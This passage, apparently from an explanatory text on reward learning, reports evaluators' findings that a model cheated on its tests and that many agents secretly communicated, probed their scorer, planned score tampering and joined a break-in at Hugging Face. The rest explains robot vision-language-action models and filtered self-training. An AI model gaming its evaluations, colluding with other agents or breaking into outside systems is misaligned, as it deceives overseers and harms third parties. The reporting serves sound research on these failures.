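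METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. It had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct program, a descendant of the 2022 loop. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

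| What METR does with the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and judges from other evidence that the model is not far ahead of its competitors.

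The model cheated often enough to disrupt the measurement, as one would expect if training had rewarded passing scores, including some obtained by exploiting weak tests. This does not prove that training caused the cheating, because people also cheat on tests and write about it, so a model trained only to imitate human text would sometimes cheat too. METR did not publish a comparison with the same model before its reinforcement learning, and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate of cheating.

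METR considered it a good sign that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR could publish it, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Agents that studied their scorer

An incident a few weeks later shows more about what such agents try to achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other route. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness.

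OpenAI had intended to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

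Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the required proof without breaking into anything. Most did not simply submit it. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained the proof improperly. Hundreds then spent days looking for ways past this check. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was apparently to find out how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning. Others were looking for solutions to their tasks or useful credentials.

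OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. It evaluated only the proof, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. They acted on an incorrect prediction about how they would be scored. This is hard to explain as a habit reinforced by scoring, like the corridor robot's tendency to go right, because a fixed habit does not require research into the scorer.

At least one agent prepared a way to tamper with the scoring, but dropped the plan after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%. The agent wrote out a comparison of actions by their expected score, which is close to what the planning claim about reward maximizers describes.

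Some agents, however, ran experiments that could make them fail their own task in order to collect information for the other agents, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. The sacrifice was sometimes small, since agents that had little computing budget left or already expected disqualification had less to lose. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included working together in certain cases. Whatever the explanation, "maximizes the reward of its own episode" does not describe these agents accurately.

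In the first hours, too, most of the messages were about valid solutions to the tasks, and work on deceiving the scorer dominated later. Turner's test for a reward optimizer requires a choice between the reward and the task. An impossible task doesn't offer that choice, because the only way to pass is to cheat. Many agents in the incident kept trying to pass when the task could not be done, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. The incident doesn't show what they would have done if an honest solution had been available but unrewarded.

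The evidence calls for caution. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis. They say it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The records cover agents that had found the message board, a small part of all those OpenAI launched, so they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour was. A model's written reasoning may also leave out part of what determines its actions.

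The cause is unresolved. The score was part of the agents' instructions, so a model trained mainly to complete whatever it is given might have behaved similarly without any general tendency to seek reward. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators in such cases to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour, which could take weeks or months and would require much deeper access to the developer's data.

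## RT-2 and its successors: robot actions as text tokens

SayCan's language model chose from a fixed list of skills, and separate networks moved the arm. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind trained a language model, RT-2, to write the movements itself as short strings of numbers. They called it a *vision-language-action model*, meaning a network that first learns from images and text and then also learns to output robot actions.

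The number format came from RT-1, a much smaller transformer. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained RT-1 by plain behaviour cloning on about 130,000 human demonstrations, which they collected with 13 robots in office kitchens over 17 months. The demonstrations covered more than 700 instructions, such as "place water bottle upright", and every demonstration was successful. The data was therefore already selected for reward, as with Gato, but here the demonstrators were people.

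At each step, RT-1 reads the last six camera images and the instruction and outputs 11 numbers. Seven control the arm and gripper, three control the wheeled base, and one switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. RT-1 divides the range of each continuous number into 256 equal bins. The network has only 35 million parameters, because a larger one could not easily produce the three actions per second that the robot needs.

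RT-1 had a success rate of 97% on familiar instructions and 76% on 21 new ones that combined known verbs and objects in new ways. A network of similar size with Gato's architecture, trained on the same demonstrations, reached 65% and 52%. RT-1's success rate fell to 59% in unfamiliar kitchens and on unfamiliar counter surfaces.

### Writing a movement as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, kept the 256 bins and replaced the small network with large models that could already answer questions about pictures. One was PaLI-X, in versions with 5 and 55 billion parameters, and the other was PaLM-E, with 12 billion. With $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ for the limits of a movement, encoding and decoding work like this:

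$$b=\left\lfloor 256\cdot\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}\right\rfloor,\qquad \hat x=x_{\min}+\frac{b+0.5}{256}\,(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the upper limit goes into bin 255. If the robot's hand can move between −64 and +64 mm along each axis in one step, each bin is 0.5 mm wide. A move of 12.3 mm falls into bin 152, which decodes to its midpoint, 12.25 mm. The rounding error is at most 0.25 mm, and it has little chance to build up because the next prediction starts from a new camera image.

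A full RT-2 action has eight numbers. In one of the paper's examples, someone tells the robot "I'm hungry", and the model decides to pick up a chocolate bar and writes "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". With the range above for positions and an assumed range of −32 to +32 degrees for rotations, this decodes to:

| Token | Controls | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop or continue | Continue (presumably, since all the printed examples start with 1) |
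| 128, 124, 136 | Position of the hand | 0.25, −1.75 and 4.25 mm |
| 121, 158, 111 | Rotation of the hand | −1.6, 7.6 and −4.1 degrees |
| 255 | Gripper | Top of its range |

PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the token for "158" represents bin 158. PaLM-E had no such tokens, so the team overwrote its 256 rarest tokens. Neither network needs new parts, whereas Gato had to learn text and actions together from random weights.

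Each robot example in the training data consists of a camera image, a question asking what action the robot should take to complete the task, and the string of numbers as the answer. The team mixed these examples with the models' original web data, such as captions and questions about photographs. Robot examples made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. The loss is ordinary next-token prediction, which on the robot examples amounts to behaviour cloning. At run time, the program restricts the model's output to action tokens when the robot has to move.

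### New objects and instructions, but no new motions

RT-2 and RT-1 learned from the same robot data, so a comparison shows what the larger pretrained models contributed. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, 12 billion parameters | RT-2, 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| New objects, easy / hard | 31 / 43 | 84 / 76 | 70 / 62 |
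| New backgrounds, easy / hard | 71 / 9 | 75 / 71 | 96 / 48 |
| New environments, easy / hard | 26 / 14 | 36 / 33 | 63 / 35 |
| Average of the six tests above | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Instructions with symbols | 16 | 36 | 82 |
| Instructions that need reasoning | 16 | 43 | 46 |
| Instructions about people | 20 | 43 | 53 |

The larger models did no better on familiar tasks. They about doubled the success rate with unfamiliar objects and scenes, and they also did better on instructions unlike any in the robot data, such as pushing a can on top of a picture of a heart or moving a banana near the sum of two plus one. Averaged over these instructions, the largest model succeeded 60% of the time and RT-1 17%. The team ran each instruction at most five times, so the results for individual instructions are imprecise. The 12-billion-parameter model also had some advantage because PaLM-E's original training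 had included similar robot images, though without any movements.

RT-2 is up to 1,500 times the size of RT-1, but its pretraining also contributes to the difference. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from random weights averaged only 9% success on the new objects and scenes. Starting from the pretrained weights raised this to 42%, and also keeping web data in the training mixture raised it to 44%. Keeping the web data helped the 55-billion-parameter model more, raising its average from 52% to 63%, probably because the model forgot less of what it had learned in pretraining.

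Brohan and colleagues found that web data gave RT-2 no new motions. It did badly at picking things up by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding a towel. In a related tabletop test, the model found the right object, a pen, but pushed it so that it rolled off the table. Text and photographs evidently helped the model work out which object an instruction referred to, but they contain little information about how hard to push it.

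RT-2 therefore exceeded its demonstrators only by combining what it learned from their demonstrations with what it learned from web pages. This let it follow the instruction about the heart, which nobody in the kitchens had demonstrated, and is close to what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization. Each movement still resembled one that a person had demonstrated.

### Shared data and open weights

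If a model can learn motions only from robot recordings, more recordings should help, even those from other robots. The RT-1 team had already tested this by adding 209,000 successful grasps, performed by a reinforcement learning agent on a different arm, to the training data. This raised RT-1's success at picking objects out of a bin from 22% to 39%. Training on the other arm's grasps alone gave 0%, so RT-1 still needed recordings from its own robot.

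*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) extended the idea to a shared collection of more than a million trajectories from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot. The collection had grown to more than two million trajectories by the following year. Google trained RT-2-X, a version of RT-2, on part of the collection but kept the weights private.

OpenVLA's weights and training code are public. The model has 7 billion parameters, combines the language model Llama 2 with two image encoders, and learned from 970,000 of the shared trajectories. Its bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each movement, so extreme values don't widen them. Without this limit, one recorded jump of 640 mm in each direction would make every bin in the example above 5 mm wide.

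*OpenVLA* (2024) reports a success rate 16.5 percentage points above RT-2-X over 29 tasks, although RT-2-X is about eight times as large. OpenVLA led on one of the two robots tested, and the models were about equal on the other. OpenVLA was also trained on nearly three times as many trajectories and on cleaner data. For example, its developers removed recorded actions in which the arm did not move. RT-2-X remained better at instructions involving concepts from the web, probably because, unlike OpenVLA, it had continued to train on web data.

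Other groups could now adapt such a model with little compute. Adjusting 1.4% of OpenVLA's weights worked about as well as adjusting all of them, and took 10 to 15 hours on a single data-centre GPU. *OpenVLA* also reports that the model's main weaknesses were a success rate usually below 90% and slow speed.

### Too slow, and too easy to predict

The largest RT-2 could produce only one to three actions per second, and it needed a cloud service to do so. OpenVLA reached about six on a powerful consumer graphics card. Its developers also tested storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, and measured success on eight tasks. With 8-bit weights, the model ran at 1.2 actions per second on their hardware and succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 71% for the usual 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, which are even less precise, it ran at three actions per second and succeeded 72% of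 the time. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions predicted recorded actions about equally well, so the 8-bit version apparently failed more often because it reacted too late.

Two-armed robots for delicate work often run at 50 actions per second. With six joints and a gripper on each arm, every action has 14 numbers, so a model that outputs one token per number would need to generate 700 tokens per second. OpenVLA generates about 42 tokens per second, or six actions of seven tokens each.

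The second problem, which a faster computer would not solve, is that at 50 actions per second each action is nearly the same as the one before. A joint in smooth motion might produce the bins 140, 140, 140, 141, 141, 141, so a network can predict most tokens correctly by repeating the last one. *TokenPB* (2026) describes how this leaves models stuck with a low training loss and poor skill. Gato's developers had already found that prediction error did not track returns. At high action rates, this happens because the loss counts every token equally, but success at a task can depend on the few tokens where the movement changes.

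### Compressing the tokens

*FAST* (2025) keeps the tokens but makes each of them carry more information. The method takes a *chunk*, a series of consecutive actions, and describes the shape of the whole movement instead of its separate points. It first scales the values, mostly to between −1 and 1. Then it applies a discrete cosine transform, a tool from image compression, to each joint separately. For a chunk of $H$ values $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$, the coefficients are

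$$C_k=s_k\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}a_n\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{2H}\right)$$

where $s_0=\sqrt{1/H}$ and the other $s_k$ are $\sqrt{2/H}$. $C_0$ describes the average position, $C_1$ a slow drift, and higher coefficients faster wiggles.

If a joint moves through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the four coefficients are 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. FAST multiplies them by 10 and rounds, which gives 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps returns 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so two non-zero numbers describe the movement quite well. In a longer smooth chunk, nearly all the coefficients become zero. FAST then merges common runs of numbers into single tokens, using the same technique that builds word pieces for language models. Its vocabulary has 1,024 tokens. The network now has fewer tokens to generate, and it can't do well by copying the last one, because neighbouring tokens no longer describe nearly identical positions.

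*FASTer* (2025) replaces the cosine transform with a learned compressor and generates action tokens in blocks to save time. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several other learned schemes and adds one meant to give similar movements similar tokens.

### Generating the movement without tokens

The other solution is to output the numbers directly. A revised version of OpenVLA, described in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), replaces the layer that chooses tokens with a small network that outputs continuous values. It also produces whole chunks of actions at once, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

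Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, took a different route with *π0* (2024). It attaches an *action expert*, a separate set of weights, to a vision-language model and trains it by *flow matching*. Training mixes a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

$$x_\eta=\eta\,a+(1-\eta)\,\omega$$

and the network learns to predict the difference $\omega-a$ from the mixture. If the recorded value is 0.3, the noise is 1.1 and $\eta$ is 0.25, the network sees 0.9 and should answer 0.8. To act, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in several small steps. Small steps are necessary because the first prediction averages over all the actions that people took in similar situations. If some went left around a cup and others went right, the average would hit the cup, while gradual steps settle on one side.

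The model generates all the values in a chunk together, so generation time does not grow with each value as it does with tokens. The later model π0.6 combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter action expert and controls two arms at 50 actions per second. It still generates text, such as "pick up the coffee cup", to name the next subtask.

This design still uses action tokens during training, when π0.6 predicts movements both as FAST tokens and as continuous output. The developers prevent the action expert's errors from changing the rest of the network, so the language model learns about movement by predicting tokens, although the robot carries out the continuous output. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes current robot models as using either tokens or continuous output, with most built on language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest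 RT-2.

None of these changes affects what the model learns to do. Whether it outputs bins, coefficients or continuous values, it still imitates demonstrations.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence added reward to its training. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that trains π0.6 on its own attempts as well as on demonstrations. Each round of RECAP has three steps.

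1. The robot attempts the task, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, a human operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns a value function from all the data so far. Each step costs 1 point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so on successful attempts the value is minus the number of steps still to go.
3. The program uses the value function to calculate each action's advantage, labels the action as good or bad, and trains the robot's policy on all the data with these labels.

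RECAP calculates the advantage, which Kumar and colleagues had already conditioned on in 2019, by comparing what happened with the value function's prediction:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$ and $N$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt, and the value function predicts 100 more steps. Ten steps later, it predicts 85. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, because the robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in 10. If a sleeve had slipped and the new prediction were 130 steps, the advantage would be −40.

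If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the program inserts the words "Advantage: positive" before the action in the training sequence. Otherwise, it inserts "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The network then learns by the usual imitation losses to produce the action that follows each label, even when the action is bad. At run time, the prompt always contains "Advantage: positive".

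### Advantage compared with return

This is the principle of Decision Transformer, in which the developer labels the recordings in hindsight and then requests the good label. The formula for how a request changes the recorded policy also applies here, with "the action was better than expected" in place of "the episode returned 8". But the developer no longer needs to know which return is achievable, because a request for better-than-expected actions makes sense in nearly any situation.

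The two corridor recordings, of a robot that turned back (A) and one that reached the parcel desk (B), show another difference. The average return-to-go in these recordings is 0 on square 1 and 4.5 on square 2. Looking one step ahead gives these advantages:

| Square | Action | Recording | Return-to-go | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | A | −1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | left | A | 0 | −5.5 |
| 1 | left | A | 1 | 1 |
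| 2 | right | B | 9 | 4.5 |

Return conditioning could not find the route from square 1 to the desk because no example at square 1 had the label 8. If the robot is conditioned on advantages instead, with a threshold of 0, and sees only its current square, it always moves right from square 2. At square 1, both moves count as positive, so it picks each one half the time and earns 4.5 on average. With a threshold of 2, only the move right counts as positive, so the robot goes straight to the desk and earns 8.

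The value of square 2 carries the good result in recording B over to recording A, much as dynamic programming would. However, like Trajectory Transformer's return-to-go, this value is only the average of what the recorded robots earned, so it cannot include an imaginary 30 points for the staircase. The drawback is that the method improves on the recorded behaviour by a limited amount each time, and the stitching in this example would disappear if the look-ahead covered the whole episode. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could in principle do better, but they found their simpler estimate very reliable.

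Luck also does less damage, but it still does some. With the lottery ticket, the average value is 0.5, so the sure 0.9 points always count as positive, while the ticket does so only in the 10% of cases where it wins. The robot therefore takes the sure reward 91% of the time and earns about 0.83, compared with 0.1 when it was asked for a return of 1. With the two slot machines, the robot still plays the bad machine half the time at first, because any win counts as positive and the recorded wins are evenly split. It needs new attempts to improve. If it plays another 1,000 games and trains on the old and new ones together, about 79% of the wins come from the good machine.

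### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso with a professional machine and assembling cardboard boxes. They mainly measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Practice more than doubled the model's throughput on espresso and on a varied laundry task, and roughly halved its failures. Before practice, the model had used advantage labels in pretraining and then imitated demonstrations of the task, and it already did better than one trained by imitation alone. After practice, success rates exceeded 90% on everything except the varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

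Part of this gain may come from the human corrections, which are additional demonstrations. Two experiments left them out. In the first, throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each. The second was stricter. It counted a shirt as folded only if the collar faced up, and it used a starting position that often led the earlier model to fold the shirt wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Reward evidently changed the robot's behaviour without anyone demonstrating the correction.

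Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same practice data. The first gives high-advantage actions more weight in imitation and very little to the rest, as filtered cloning does. The resulting robot succeeded reasonably often but was slower. The second, a widely used policy-gradient method called PPO, also performed far worse than RECAP. PPO normally trains on fresh attempts by the current policy, so a fixed set of older data puts it at a disadvantage. The result supports RECAP for reusing data but does not show that it would beat PPO if practice were unlimited.

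The trained robot imitates actions that the value function labelled as good during training, and does not calculate advantages while it works. It therefore does not fit the definition of a reward maximizer, although reward shaped its behaviour through both the labels and repeated practice. The procedure still depends on people to judge the attempts, reset the scene and step in when the robot gets stuck.

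### Reinforcement learning in 2026

By 2026, several groups were adding reinforcement learning to pretrained robot models to make them more reliable. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) write in *EXPO-FT* that pretrained models consistently fall short of the reliability that real use requires. Their system trains a small second policy to edit the actions that the large pretrained model produces. It learned tasks such as hitting a pool ball into a pocket and plugging in a string of lights.

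Physical Intelligence tried a similar division of labour in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026). The method compresses the large model's internal state into a short summary, from which two small networks learn during practice, one to choose actions and the other to estimate their value. On four tasks that require precision, including installing screws and inserting an Ethernet plug, the robot became up to three times as fast at the hardest part after a few minutes to a few hours of practice. Practice can be this short because small networks can learn from far fewer attempts than a model with billions of weights.

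Some related methods go further and use what they have learned from reward to choose among actions the large model proposes. They make this choice at decision time, as Trajectory Transformer does, which makes the combined system much more like a reward maximizer than RECAP's robot is.

Slow reactions remain a problem even with continuous actions, because the scene keeps changing while a large model computes. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends the EXPO-FT method to account for this delay during training, and tests it on passing objects, balancing a ball, kicking in table soccer and picking up moving things.

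Data on success can also guide a robot model without changing its weights. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activations during 15 attempts per task, then built a filter that strengthens patterns typical of successes and weakens those typical of failures. The filter raised the average success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on real robots, which suggests that the models had already learned more than their actions showed. However, the fully trained models rarely failed on two of the three simulated benchmarks, so Miao and colleagues used versions from early in training there, which left more room for improvement. The real-robot results come from three tasks with 15 trials each.

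## Filtered and repeated imitation as reinforcement learning

A training loop like RECAP's can be simpler for language models, because a program can often check the result. The model writes solutions to many problems, and the program keeps those with a correct final answer. The developers fine-tune the model on those solutions, and the new model writes the next batch. Each training step is ordinary next-token prediction on successful examples, as in Gato's training, but Gato's developers filtered their recordings only once.

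*STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The prompt included a few worked examples, typically ten, so that the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. ReST ("Reinforced Self-Training", 2023) scored outputs on a continuous scale and trained on them several times, each time raising the score needed to stay in the data. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) replaced the continuous score with a right-or-wrong check and called the result ReST-EM.

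### The same direction as a policy gradient

Write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the model writes solution $y$ to some problem, and $r(y)$ for a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The model's success rate is $J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Because $\nabla p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

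This is the policy gradient from the corridor example with a baseline of zero. A wrong solution contributes nothing, and a correct one contributes the gradient of its log-probability. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions raises their average log-probability, and at the moment training starts, the gradient of that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\mid r(y)=1\big]=\frac{\nabla J(\theta)}{J(\theta)}$$

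The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, which the step size can compensate for. The same is true for the average success rate over many problems, as long as the developers keep every correct solution. ReST-EM keeps at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. This limit shifts the gradient's direction somewhat towards the hard problems.

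The policy-gradient robot also learned from returns below its baseline. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward makes the update less noisy but does not change its expected value, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples.

All of this is true only for the first step, after which the model differs slightly from the one that generated the solutions. A policy-gradient method would then draw new samples, while STaR keeps training on the old ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore call their method an approximation to a policy gradient. They also mention a second approximation, which is that STaR uses the model's most likely solution to each problem instead of sampling at random.

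### What repetition does

If training on one batch continues until the model fits it perfectly, each behaviour's new share is its share among the successes. A behaviour $b$ with success rate $s(b)$ goes from $p_n(b)$ to

$$p_{n+1}(b)=\frac{p_n(b)\,s(b)}{\sum_{b'}p_n(b')\,s(b')},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_n(b)\propto p_0(b)\,s(b)^n$$

Singh and colleagues derive the one-round version, in which the new weight is the reward times the old weight. Applying it $n$ times multiplies the original weight by the $n$th power of the reward.

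Suppose a model solves word problems in two ways. In only 10% of its attempts, it writes down an equation first, which succeeds 90% of the time. In the rest, it works straight from the numbers, which succeeds 60% of the time.

| Rounds | Share of the better habit | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 | 14% | 64% |
| 3 | 27% | 68% |
| 6 | 56% | 77% |
| 10 | 87% | 86% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 90% |

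One round raises the success rate by only about one percentage point, even though the gradient points in the right direction. Supervised training stops increasing the better habit's share once it reaches 14%, its share of the kept solutions, whereas a policy gradient with fresh samples would keep increasing it towards 100%. Repeating the filtering and training also moves the share towards 100%, as long as it starts above zero. The speed depends on the ratio of the two habits' success rates. If the second habit succeeded 89% of the time instead of 60%, the better one would need 197 rounds to become as common as the other.

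The two slot machines on which return conditioning failed have a much larger ratio, 0.9 to 0.1. The good machine gets half of the plays after one round of filtering, 90% after a second, and 99% after a third.

A written solution to a given problem is either right or wrong, so its success rate is 0 or 1. A perfect first round would remove every wrong solution, and further rounds would change nothing. The powers matter when luck affects the outcome, as with the slot machines, and for habits that the network carries from one problem to another.

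The formula also assumes unlimited samples. Suppose the better habit started at one in a million solutions. Under the formula, it would catch up after about 34 rounds, but a batch of 10,000 solutions would most likely not contain it, so the filter would have no examples of it to keep.

### STaR and ReST-EM in practice

Zelikman and colleagues tested GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on two datasets. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

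| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times as large as the model trained with STaR, scored 73.0 on CommonsenseQA. The STaR scores are the best that Zelikman and colleagues saw before accuracy levelled off, so they may be slightly inflated.

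The hints let the model learn from problems it fails, which otherwise provide no training signal. For those problems, the program gives the model the correct answer, and the model tries to generate reasoning that leads to it. If it succeeds, the solution goes into the training data without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided. When the task was adding long numbers, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit numbers from below 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model mostly learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add shorter ones.

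The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to get more correct solutions, more of those solutions contained faulty reasoning, and on addition the written steps eventually became meaningless. Singh and colleagues tried the hints in early experiments and dropped them for a similar reason.

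ReST-EM used Google's PaLM 2 models, which are much larger than GPT-J. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH dataset), or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems (APPS). Accuracy on unseen problems rose by about 6 percentage points on both datasets. On MATH, the largest model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, so repetition helped slightly more than extra data, though chance could account for some of these small gaps. In another test, doubling the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000 lowered the score slightly, which Singh and colleagues suspect was due to variation between runs.

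In coding, nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on new problems, even though its success on the training problems rose steadily with each round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the coding set is about a third the size of the mathematics set. If so, the loop raised the success rate on the problems it could check, as the formula predicts, but beyond some point what the model learned helped only with those problems.

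The model's own solutions also made better training data than human-written ones, even when Singh and colleagues used the same roughly 5,000 questions and one solution per question from each source. They suggest that the model learns more easily from solutions in its own style. Both STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original pretrained model in every round and keep only the new data. In ReST-EM, this preserved more of the model's ability on other coding problems than continuing from the previous round's weights, as ReST does.

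### RoboCat: one turn of the loop on real robots

A robot can't practise thousands of times an hour, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) is a successor to Gato for robot arms that dealt with both problems well enough to train on its own data. It has Gato's architecture and size, but it gets a picture of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl, instead of a demonstration.

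To add a task, people record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by remote control. The developers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on these and let it practise. They pair tasks so that one copy resets the scene for another, such as one that takes a gear off a peg and one that puts it on. A separate network, trained on episodes in which people marked the moment of success, detects whether each attempt succeeded. The developers then add the practice data to the existing data and train a new general RoboCat on all of it.

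In a controlled test with a smaller network, adding the practice data gave better results on all four tasks than adding only the 500 demonstrations per task. In most cases, the full-size RoboCat roughly matched or outperformed the specialized copies that had generated its data. It remained weak on the harder building tasks, with a success rate of 23% on towers and 17% on inverted pyramids. People operating the robot by remote control built the inverted pyramid only 52% of the time, so demonstrations were hard to collect.

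RoboCat's developers keep failed episodes and use the last camera image of each as its goal. This is Schmidhuber's hindsight idea applied to images instead of returns. Filtering matters less than in STaR because the goal image partly determines which behavior is selected.

Bousmalis and colleagues ran the loop only once. They write that it "partially" implements reinforcement learning, and they note that people start and stop the data collection and that no learning happens while the robot is moving. Neither condition changes the formula, but running a single round limits the effect of the selection.

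### Expert iteration: a search inside the loop

STaR descends from *expert iteration*, a 2017 method that uses a search where STaR uses a filter. A fast "apprentice" network proposes moves, a slow search uses the network to find better ones, and the network learns to imitate the search. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which started from random play and learned without human games.

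AlphaZero plays against itself, and in each position it runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by its network. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search looks ahead and spends 60 of its 100 simulations on that move. AlphaZero then trains the network to give the sacrifice a probability of 60%. It also trains the network to predict who won the game, which makes the next search more accurate. The next game starts with a better network, and the search improves on it again.

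The filter in STaR evaluates a whole solution by its result, and the model can learn only from successes it has produced. AlphaZero's search evaluates each move separately, so a good move can gain probability even in a lost game. The search can also raise a move's probability from 10% to 60% in one step, whereas the word-problem filter raised it from 10% to 14%. The search requires an exact simulator and a useful value estimate, which are available for chess but not for most conversations. AlphaZero's network learned entirely by imitating a search for the highest chance of winning.

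### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty that keeps the new model $\pi$ close to the starting model $\pi_0$. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The formula is the same as CICERO's, with the starting model in the place of human play. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that it equals

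$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. This target has the form of Bayes' rule because it multiplies a prior, the starting model, by a factor that measures how strongly the evidence favours each output. Training with a reward and a penalty amounts to updating the starting model on the assumption that its outputs are good, and $\beta$ controls how much that evidence counts.

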